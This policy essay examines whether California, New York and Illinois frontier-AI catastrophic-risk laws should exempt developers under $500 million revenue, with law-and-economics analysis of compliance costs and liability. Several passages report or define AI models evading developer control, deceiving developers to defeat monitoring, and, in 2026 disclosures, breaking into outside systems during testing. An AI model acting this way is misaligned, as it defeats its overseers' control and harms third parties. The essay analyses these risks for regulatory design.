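# Should catastrophic-risk AI rules exempt developers by firm size?

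## What is a firm-size exemption, and which AI laws have one?

A firm-size exemption frees a company from some or all of a law's duties if its revenue, staff, market value or spending is below a set amount. Since 2025, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. All three laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act also covers such models, but it sets duties by features of the model instead of the developer's size.

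Two laboratories could train equally capable models with the same amount of computing power, so that if one model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the other could too. Yet in California, a laboratory that earned $10 billion last year must publish a plan for managing that danger and follow it, while one that has investors but no customers and earned nothing need not write a plan. Supporters of this difference point to the cost of compliance for small companies, and critics answer that the danger comes from the model. Judging between these arguments requires knowing what the laws measure and how much they excuse smaller companies from doing.

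### What a law can measure

A law's trigger is the test that decides whether the law covers a developer or a model. It can depend on the model, such as the computation used to train it or its results in tests of dangerous abilities; on the firm, such as its revenue or headcount; on an activity, such as spending on training; or on use, meaning the setting in which somebody puts the model to work. New York's original law used spending on training. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he criticized the bill for not considering use, specifically whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or handles sensitive data (veto message reprinted in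 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of a later bill).

The three state laws begin with a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's computers perform in training a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, just under four months of uninterrupted work. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total along with the original run. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". Compute is fairly easy to measure, and the laws use it as a proxy for the danger the legislators had in mind.

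They defined the danger closely. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

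- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not count a fall in share prices as damage, and it does not cover information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere. Illinois uses the same wording, and Cooley reports that New York's amended definition also matches California's. The definition does not depend on the developer's revenue, and legislators use size only when assigning duties.

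A law can lighten the burden on small firms in several ways. A full exemption removes the firm from the law. Tiering gives every covered developer some duties and adds more as it grows. Lighter paperwork keeps a duty but requires a shorter document, and lower fees change only who pays for the regulator. The state laws combine several of these approaches. California requires a transparency report from every frontier developer that releases a model, but requires much less detail from the smaller ones. Illinois charges only large developers for the cost of running its law.

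### The enacted laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

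| Law | Compute test | Size test | Owed below the size line | Added above the size line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular summaries on internal use; anonymous reporting channel for staff |
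| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Further duties close to California's, including quarterly summaries on internal use; payments towards the cost of oversight |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit, a disclosure filing and fees |
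| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations by default; other features of the model can also count | No revenue or staff test | No size line | No size line |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's law changed the most before it was enacted. Negotiators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection but kept an exemption for academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the transparency report as a duty of all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, an unofficial digest of the bill,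 covers the reporting deadlines and quarterly summaries.

The Illinois law is the strictest of the three for large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, to have no financial interest in that auditor, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The audits and the safety framework start in 2028. A firm that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

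These laws count the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share an owner with it. A tiny laboratory inside a rich conglomerate therefore counts as large. The test also uses past revenue, so a laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2026 stays in California's lower tier until January 2027, regardless of what its models can do.

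The $500 million revenue test affects only developers that have passed the compute test of 10^26 operations but have revenue below $500 million. A company that trains only models below the compute threshold falls outside all three state laws, whether it is a start-up or has $50 billion in sales. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that firms building products only on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York either.

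This fits a little awkwardly with the purpose California's legislators stated in the findings of SB 53, which was to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test mostly achieves that by itself. The revenue test helps companies that have trained a frontier model as the statute defines one. However, the committee's July analysis cited a projection that by 2030 some models would take 10,000 times the training compute of 2023. If that is roughly right, a model just over 10^26 operations will soon be well behind the leaders, and the revenue test would spare some companies that really are behind the frontier. But it would also spare a small company with one of the most advanced models.

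The European rule differs from the three American laws in both its compute threshold and its treatment of developer size. According to an expert working group quoted in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a model that took 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. The regulator may also weigh the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, test results, and the model's reach in the market (10,000 registered business users is enough). A scientific panel can flag models that these criteria do not capture. Models with wide reach or high training costs do tend to come from large developers, but none of the criteria is the developer's own revenue or headcount. Because the European compute threshold is lower, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European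 presumption and outside all three American laws.

As of July 2026, the United States had no equivalent federal statute, only bills and drafts. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that without a federal law, the three state laws together form a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

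### What a smaller frontier developer owes in practice

The AGORA text of California's statute imposes real duties on developers below the $500 million threshold but provides very little means of enforcing them. News coverage can leave the impression that these laws exempt such developers entirely. WTTW News, for example, described the Illinois act as raising requirements for models that generate more than $500 million.

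A developer below the revenue threshold must include seven items in its transparency report: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary model card, the fact sheet that developers often publish with a release, would cover all seven. None of the items concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Only a large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the part that outside evaluators played.

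The report is also required only when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party (giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count). A laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house does not have to produce a report. A large developer in the same position must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. So the developer in the opening example that sells nothing may well not have to produce even the reduced version of the report.

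Incident reporting is the more serious duty, and it applies to frontier developers of every size. Most of the events they must report have already hurt somebody, such as theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, or a loss of control that does. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer has 15 days to report this, even if nobody is hurt, when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. But the developer can report the deception only if someone notices it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess such dangers and how they identify incidents, and to follow those descriptions. Smaller developers must report the incidents they discover, but SB 53 does not require them to look for any.

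Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Unlike the rest of the law, this protection extends to dangers from the developer's models trained with less than 10^26 operations. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a firm with no duty to write a safety framework may employ few or no such people.

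The act's penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Nothing else in the chapter fines a smaller frontier developer for the same conduct, so a smaller firm that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. Morrison Foerster's 2025 summary mentions a civil penalty for noncompliance, enforceable by the attorney general, which a reader could take to cover every developer with a duty under the act. The committee's September analysis records the penalty section's wording but gives no reason for it.

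A covered employee who suffers retaliation can still sue, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a prosecutor might try to use a more general statute against a small developer, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that.

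Illinois legislators went a step further. Their penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply only to large frontier developers, and the act creates no private right of action. An employee of a smaller laboratory there would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. Although both states formally have tiered rules, frontier developers below the $500 million threshold are close to fully exempt from enforcement.

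### How the revenue test entered SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, covered models that passed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that the bill focused too much on expensive models, not that it covered too many small firms. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". After the veto, he convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

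As of early July 2025, SB 53 used only a compute test to decide which developers it covered. Wiener described them to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection as companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. For the July 16 hearing, he agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee said the condition was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" and noted that the figure had recently appeared in a transparency proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

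The committee's argument for that amendment is thin. It quoted the working group's view that training compute is an imperfect measure, best used as a low-effort first filter for developers who may deserve closer scrutiny, and presented the revenue test as a response "to these concerns". Adding a second test after a first filter is reasonable, but the working group was concerned about how well compute identifies the models that matter, and a regulator learns nothing more about a model from its developer's revenue. The working group's report had also advised against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. The committee's July analysis contains no estimate of what compliance would cost a start-up, and no example of a firm with less than $100 million in revenue that the compute test would have covered.

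By September 2025 the figure had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There is no separate argument for choosing $500 million over $100 million or any other number, and it appears to be the result of bargaining.

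The September version raised the revenue threshold and also split the duties into tiers. In the July version, every duty fell on "large developers", so a developer below the threshold would have had none. With this change, a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue went from a full exemption to the basic duties, while one with $300 million went from the full duties to the basic ones. The committee explained that developers with more resources would have stricter duties, while the rest would keep a baseline of transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

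In letters to the committee, Anthropic supported the bill and welcomed its relief for smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted further amendments. They argued, among other complaints, that the bill's duties should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they quoted the working group's warning in support. Their members presumably include companies that would carry the full duties while smaller rivals did not, so the groups have an interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

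In finding (n) of SB 53, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", and that further legislation may then be necessary. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report promptly to the legislature on discovering that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted law instead gives the Department of Technology the broader but weaker task of recommending updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. Among other things, the law instructs the department to see that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. The present definition excludes a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, even though it is well-resourced by any ordinary reading.

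New York's RAISE Act originally used spending thresholds, which would have covered a firm that spent $1 billion on training compute and had no revenue. An amendment replaced them with a $500 million revenue test identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted the same threshold a few months later.

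## Does catastrophic risk depend on the model or on the size of the firm?

California's legislators justified the revenue test as relief for start-ups. They did not claim that a model is safer because its developer earns less, and critics of firm-size exemptions start from that gap. These critics want every frontier developer to have the full duties that now fall only on large ones. Their case has four premises:

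1. The worst harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and on who can reach it.
2. A small firm can build a model at or near the frontier.
3. Some harms can occur before a firm sells anything, through theft of the model or during training, testing and internal use.
4. A small firm protects its model no better than a large firm does, and may protect it worse.

If all four premises are true, a developer's small size is not evidence that its model is safe, and an exemption needs another justification, such as the cost of compliance. The fourth premise is the least certain, but critics can drop its second half because their argument only requires that small laboratories be no safer than large ones.

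### Capabilities and access

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and it works the same way on anyone's chips. If it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it acquired that ability in training, regardless of its developer's income. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) lists the harms that laws on frontier models generally address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and disinformation, and loss of control over the AI. The damage in each case depends on how capable the model is and on who is directing it, if anyone is.

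Access to a model matters as much as its capability. Putting a model on a public website lets millions of people use it, instead of the few who could use it on one guarded computer. Safeguards also limit access, because a user who cannot get past them cannot use the model's dangerous abilities. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter those requests out.

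The first premise needs a correction, because a model's weights have no effect until somebody runs them, and the resulting system also includes tools, instructions and computing power. Caputo points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get better results when they use more compute to do so. So if two firms have identical weights but one has a hundred times as many chips, that firm's system may be more dangerous. This is the best argument for a size test.

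### Reaching the frontier with little revenue

The revenue test matters only for firms that have passed the compute test. Anthropic told the California committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That may be right, but it predicts how many small firms will train such a model, not how dangerous the model will be if one does. If the number is close to zero, the choice between exempting small firms and imposing full duties on them will affect hardly any firms.

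A well-funded start-up can afford to train a model that crosses the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip performs a million billion operations a second, the training run takes about 28 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $56 million. Chips usually run below their top speed, and failed experiments, data and salaries could multiply the bill several times, but some laboratories have raised far more than that without selling anything.

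Matching the best models is harder because the leaders keep improving them, but Caputo describes how small firms might still catch up. By early 2025, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A shortage of good text may have been one cause. If larger runs stopped helping, the leaders would stall at a "pretraining frontier" and other firms would reach it within months or a few years. The leaders would then need fewer scarce chips, the price of computing power would fall, and some of their researchers might leave to start rival laboratories.

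Caputo also describes a possible outcome that favors the largest companies, in which they find new ways to turn computing power into progress, such as longer reasoning, training data written by other models, or automated research. Events since early 2025 fit this outcome better, as the best models have kept improving quickly and the largest companies have kept spending more on data centers.

A company that is small in every respect will therefore probably trail the leaders, although people disagree about how far, often citing the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The second premise is much more likely to hold for a pre-revenue lab, which has raised money and trains models but sells nothing yet. Such a lab can use investors' money to buy the same chips that a larger company buys from revenue.

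### Harm before the first sale

A model can do damage as soon as it works, even if it has earned no revenue. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer may also connect the model to its own code and networks long before release. California's legislators recognized these dangers by including rules on stolen weights and internal use in SB 53.

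Several incidents in 2026 support the third premise. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which models it was training or testing got into outside organizations' computer systems, without a customer asking for anything harmful. None of the disclosures described damage close to the statutory level for a catastrophe, but the models did act outside their developers' control, which the state laws name as one route to a catastrophe.

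These incidents are not evidence that small firms are riskier, because the two companies that disclosed them both have revenue far above $500 million. Large companies run more training and more tests, so they would have more accidents even if they were equally careful. They also have more staff to notice an accident and more outsiders asking about it. A small laboratory could have had the same trouble and either not noticed or not disclosed it. The incidents do show that danger can arise before a developer has revenue, so a test based on last year's sales will miss it in a laboratory that has not started selling.

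### Are small laboratories less careful?

There is little public evidence comparing security or safety staffing at small and large frontier laboratories, so the fourth premise rests mostly on analogy and on theories about incentives. A small laboratory could be either more or less secure than a large one. It may have no full-time security team, and its few engineers may be rushing to release something before the money runs out. But it also has fewer employees who could leak the weights, fewer products for an attacker to probe, and perhaps less attention from foreign spies.

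Workplace safety offers a loose comparison. In *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) note that small establishments have much higher rates of deaths or serious injuries than larger ones, a pattern they examined using federal accident investigations from 1992 to 2001. But an establishment is a single site, and a small site can belong to a huge company. Workplace accidents also have little in common with the theft of model weights. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that small operations are naturally safer, but it does not show whether a small AI laboratory would be less safe than a large one, or by how much.

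### The judgment-proof problem

Economists have a more general reason to expect firms with few assets, even competent ones, to take too little care. A firm is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. A court can take no more than the firm owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the firm less than it should.

Suppose a laboratory's model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, for an expected loss of $10 million. If the laboratory has only $200 million in assets, it expects to pay 1% of that, or $2 million. The remaining $8 million falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Shavell (1986) used the same assets and harm in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, in an example about an electric utility with a nuclear plant.

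In his model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes a loss, L, that exceeds the firm's assets, y. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm that must pay for any harm it causes, and that considers only its average result, minimizes x + p(x)y, because it can lose no more than its assets. Each extra dollar of care therefore saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care.

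Suppose that $3 million of extra security would cut the laboratory's risk from 1% to 0.5%. The security is worth buying for society because it would reduce expected harm by $5 million. But the laboratory's expected payment would fall by only $1 million, so it would rather keep the $3 million. The same gap distorts the decision to build the model. If the project is worth $4 million to the laboratory and nothing to anyone else, the laboratory will go ahead despite $10 million in expected harm.

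Courts can reduce the problem by applying a negligence rule, under which a firm that took proper care owes nothing if an accident happens. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. Suppose the $3 million security measure counts as proper care. Under strict liability, a firm will buy it only if its assets exceed $600 million, because halving the risk then saves the firm more than $3 million. Under negligence, assets of $300 million are enough, because the measure removes the firm's entire expected payment. A laboratory with $400 million would therefore buy the measure under negligence but not under strict liability, while the one with $200 million would refuse under either rule.

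T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that a firm close to insolvency might take as much care as society wants, or more, because an accident would wipe out the money it saved by being careless. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon replied in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that the owners would pay out the firm's spare money to themselves as dividends. Their reply fits AI start-ups poorly, since start-ups usually keep their investors' cash to spend on chips and staff. But Beard's effect is very small when accidents are rare. At a 1% risk, a dollar spent on safety effectively costs a laboratory about 99 cents, and the laboratory with $200 million still gets only about a fifth of the benefit.

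A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the laboratory bought $1 billion of cover, four-fifths of the premium would go toward losses that it would never have borne. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore recommends requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic losses. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, the firm may take even less care than it would uninsured, because its own assets are no longer at risk.

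A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that ought to be operating. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 that could cause several million dollars of harm in a bad accident. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000.

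Safety rules avoid some of these difficulties because they apply before any harm occurs. A regulator can fine a laboratory for having no safety framework, and a firm with $200 million can pay a $1 million fine. Shavell thinks direct regulation immediately helps correct weak incentives to take care, although its value depends on how well the regulator designs the rules. It does less to stop firms from starting too many risky projects, because a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the expected harm. This is a problem for firm-size exemptions, because the firms that the states have exempted from most of the safety rules may also have the least to lose in a lawsuit.

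Large firms can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, points out that this matters only for large catastrophes. These laws are aimed at such events. A company with $300 billion in assets has good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, but it would pay at most a tenth of a $3 trillion harm. Liability alone is therefore not enough even for the largest firms, which strengthens the case for safety rules but doesn't show that small firms need different ones.

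A firm's ability to pay also depends on its assets and debts, which its revenue may not reflect. A pre-revenue lab with $5 billion in the bank could pay for a $1 billion accident in full. A company with $600 million in sales and heavy debts might pay very little, and those debts would weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) explains that when a firm goes bankrupt, secured lenders are paid before accident victims. The judgment-proof problem is therefore an argument against exempting poorly capitalized firms, which the revenue test identifies only roughly.

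### Did liability move hazardous work to small firms?

If small firms can escape liability, large companies have a reason to pass dangerous work to them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in the rate at which small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure and can lead to large damages. By the time the disease appears, a small firm that did the dangerous work may have few assets or may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s encouraged companies to divest such work.

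Researchers found that small firms formed at an unusually high rate in hazardous industries compared with the general trend. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) reports their estimate that the incentive to evade liability had produced roughly 20% more small corporations in the economy.

In one such arrangement, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin (1999) report in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and that Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid the fine.

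Hansmann and Kraakman later questioned how general the pattern is, pointing out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not separate subsidiaries of large companies from independent small firms. This distinction would matter under the AI laws because they add affiliates' revenue together. A large AI company could not avoid the full duties by moving its training to a subsidiary, but an independent firm like Life Sciences would fall below the threshold.

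Brooks offers the clearest counterexample. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which allowed unlimited liability for spills. The share of domestic crude shipments that roughly 20 of the largest oil companies carried themselves rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed above 60% through 1996, although many observers had expected the big oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with few assets.

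His explanation is that a large company may have to pay for its contractor's accident anyway, and a contractor with little to lose is more likely to have one. In his example, an accident does $1,000 of damage and the contractor has $500. Contracting out is worthwhile for the large company if its chance of having to cover the unpaid damages is below 70%. If the damage doubles to $2,000, the break-even chance falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore lead a large company to keep dangerous work in-house.

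But other shipping figures suggest the opposite. Van 't Veld and his coauthors cite an estimate that companies with only one ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Both sets of figures can be right, since Brooks counted domestic shipments of crude and the tanker estimate measures ship ownership. Most of that period also came before the new law.

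Research on pollution gives more support to the idea that small firms do riskier work than to the idea that liability creates more small firms. Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills from 1987 to 1995 in states with and without strict liability for polluters. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, after accounting for the greater likelihood that states with worse spills would adopt it. Their results were also consistent with the theory that firms hand riskier production to smaller firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, in the abstract of a later version, concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but have not necessarily become more numerous.

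*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) provides the best evidence on how liability protection affects the care firms take. It examines a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% relative to others. Lower spending on pollution control seems to be the reason, since the subsidiaries had not increased production. This tests Shavell's mechanism more directly than a count of small firms does, but the effect is modest and the subsidiaries belonged to larger companies. Steady pollution also differs greatly from a rare AI catastrophe, which has no accident record to study.

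### When a large firm makes the same model more dangerous

Supporters of a size test can accept that capability comes from the model and still argue that large firms create more risk. A large firm has more users, runs more copies at once and uses more compute for each task. Suppose two companies have identical models, one with 100,000 users and the other with 100 million. If one user in ten million would attempt an attack and could get past the safeguards, the smaller company has about a 1% chance of having such a user, while the larger company is almost certain to have one. A rare fault will also appear sooner in a model that performs a billion tasks a day than in one that performs a million.

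This calculation treats attackers as evenly spread among users, which they probably aren't. Someone planning an attack will prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, so a small developer with poor filters could attract far more than its share of dangerous users. Still, if the two companies protect their models equally well, the larger one will usually have the greater chance of misuse, and it makes sense for a law to take that into account.

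How much reach matters depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Does it grow with the developer's reach? |
|---|---|
| Mass persuasion or disinformation | Yes, because the effect adds up across the people the model talks to |
| One fault affecting many businesses at once | Yes, because more businesses depend on the same model |
| Cyberattack by the model itself, or loss of control | Partly; more copies and compute allow faster or larger attacks, but one copy might spread to other computers |
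| Help with a biological weapon | More users make an attempt more likely, but do not make a successful weapon deadlier |
| Misuse after theft of the weights | Very little, because the thief can supply the computers and find the users |
| Misuse of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | Very little, because the model can spread far beyond the developer's own customers |

Mass persuasion and ordinary software faults that spread through the economy are the two harms that grow most clearly with a model's reach, but the American definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes them. Reach is therefore a weaker reason for a size test in the American laws than it would be in a law about social disruption. The European Union's approach is easier to defend on this point because it treats a model's market reach as one sign of systemic risk and does not exempt a capable model because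 its reach is small.

Regulators also have limited time. Caputo argues that focusing on a few large companies has kept regulation narrow and put its costs on the firms best able to bear them, and that more companies at the frontier would stretch regulators' resources. Some scholars would go further and regulate large AI firms instead of individual models. A regulator with a small staff can sensibly inspect the company with 100 million users first, and a law can give that company extra duties to monitor misuse. But a laboratory with a few hundred users can still have its model weights stolen, so having few users is a poor reason to excuse it from assessing that risk.

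## Would full duties crush small labs or protect the largest ones?

If a small laboratory's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, lighter rules for the small laboratory need a justification other than safety, and the usual one is cost. Much of the compliance work is the same for every firm, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Some small firms may give up or never start, which would leave the market to the largest companies. Regulators and auditors also have limited time, and supporters of lighter rules want them to spend it on the companies with the most customers.

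The standard economic argument for exempting small firms is a good one for many kinds of regulation. It is weaker for catastrophic risk because it assumes that a smaller firm does less harm.

### Why compliance costs weigh more on small firms

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) lists several that come with regulation: finding out what a rule requires, buying equipment, designing forms and training staff. These cost about the same whether a firm employs five people or five hundred. A large firm can also give the work to a specialist, while in a small one the owner often does it, more slowly.

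Much of the cost of meeting the full duties in the AI laws doesn't depend on a company's size. A laboratory needs much the same safety framework for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, and testing a model for help with biological weapons costs the same whatever the model earns. Some of the work grows with the company, since a larger one usually has more models to assess and more staff to supervise.

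Bradford reports an estimate that all federal regulation in 2000 cost firms with fewer than 20 workers $6,975 per employee, 60% more than the figure for larger firms. He warns that such figures are rough, because firms surveyed about their costs have a reason to exaggerate and agencies forecasting the cost of their own rules have a reason to guess low. But most of the studies he reviewed found that compliance costs small firms more relative to their size. *Regulation and small business*, Douglas and Land Pejoska's survey of research for the Australian Treasury, reaches this conclusion too, for rules that are the same for every firm. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, used nearly five decades of data on American federal rules and found that small firms seem to cope less well when the rules for their industry multiply.

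### A simple model of exemptions

Suppose a firm produces q units a year and each unit does h dollars of harm to other people. A rule removes a share e of that harm and costs the firm a fixed F dollars a year. The rule then prevents heq dollars of harm, and it is worth applying only if that exceeds F. Society does better by exempting every firm with output below

q* = F / (he).

For example, suppose each unit a factory makes does $10 of harm, and the rule halves that harm but costs each factory $100,000 to follow. Then q*, the output at which the harm prevented equals the compliance cost, is 20,000 units. The rule would prevent only $25,000 of harm at a factory that makes 5,000 units, but $400,000 at one that makes 80,000.

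Bradford also includes a compliance cost for each unit. If that cost is $1 in the example, the net benefit per unit falls from $5 to $4, and the threshold rises to 25,000 units. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, found that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for smaller firms can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

These models leave out some costs of the exemption itself. For instance, somebody has to decide which firms qualify, and firms may change their behavior to qualify. Bradford concludes that exemptions for small firms may or may not be efficient once such costs are counted.

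Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) models firms that can shrink to become exempt. Regulated firms still do some harm, but exempt firms do more per unit. Suppose a firm makes 100 units under the rules and each does $2 of harm, for a total of $200. If the firm shrinks to 50 units to escape the rules and each unit then does $3 of harm, the total falls to $150. If each exempt unit does $5 of harm, the total rises to $250. An exemption can therefore reduce or increase harm, depending on how much the firm shrinks and how much the rules were reducing the harm from each unit.

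Kaplow finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption loses as much profit from lower sales as it saves on compliance. These amounts cancel out, so the first effect on society is the change in harm. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firms are willing to shrink. An exemption also attracts less efficient firms that would have stayed out of a regulated market. If those firms do enough harm, having no exemption can be best, however expensive compliance is.

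Kaplow's approach also limits how much weight to give a small firm's closure. If owners close a firm to avoid a cost of $3 million a year, they expected it to earn them less than that, so they lose less by closing than by complying. But he assumes that customers pay the same price however many firms leave, and he sets aside competition policy and the difficulty some good firms have raising money. Supporters of lighter AI rules worry about those effects, so his results do not settle the question for AI.

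### When harm does not grow with the firm

The simple model and Bradford both assume that a firm with no output does no harm. This is reasonable for his examples, because a closed factory emits no smoke and a minimum wage helps no one at a firm without workers. Bradford points out that the right measure of size depends on the law. It could be the number of workers for a wage law, the amount of money raised for a securities law or a factory's output for a pollution law.

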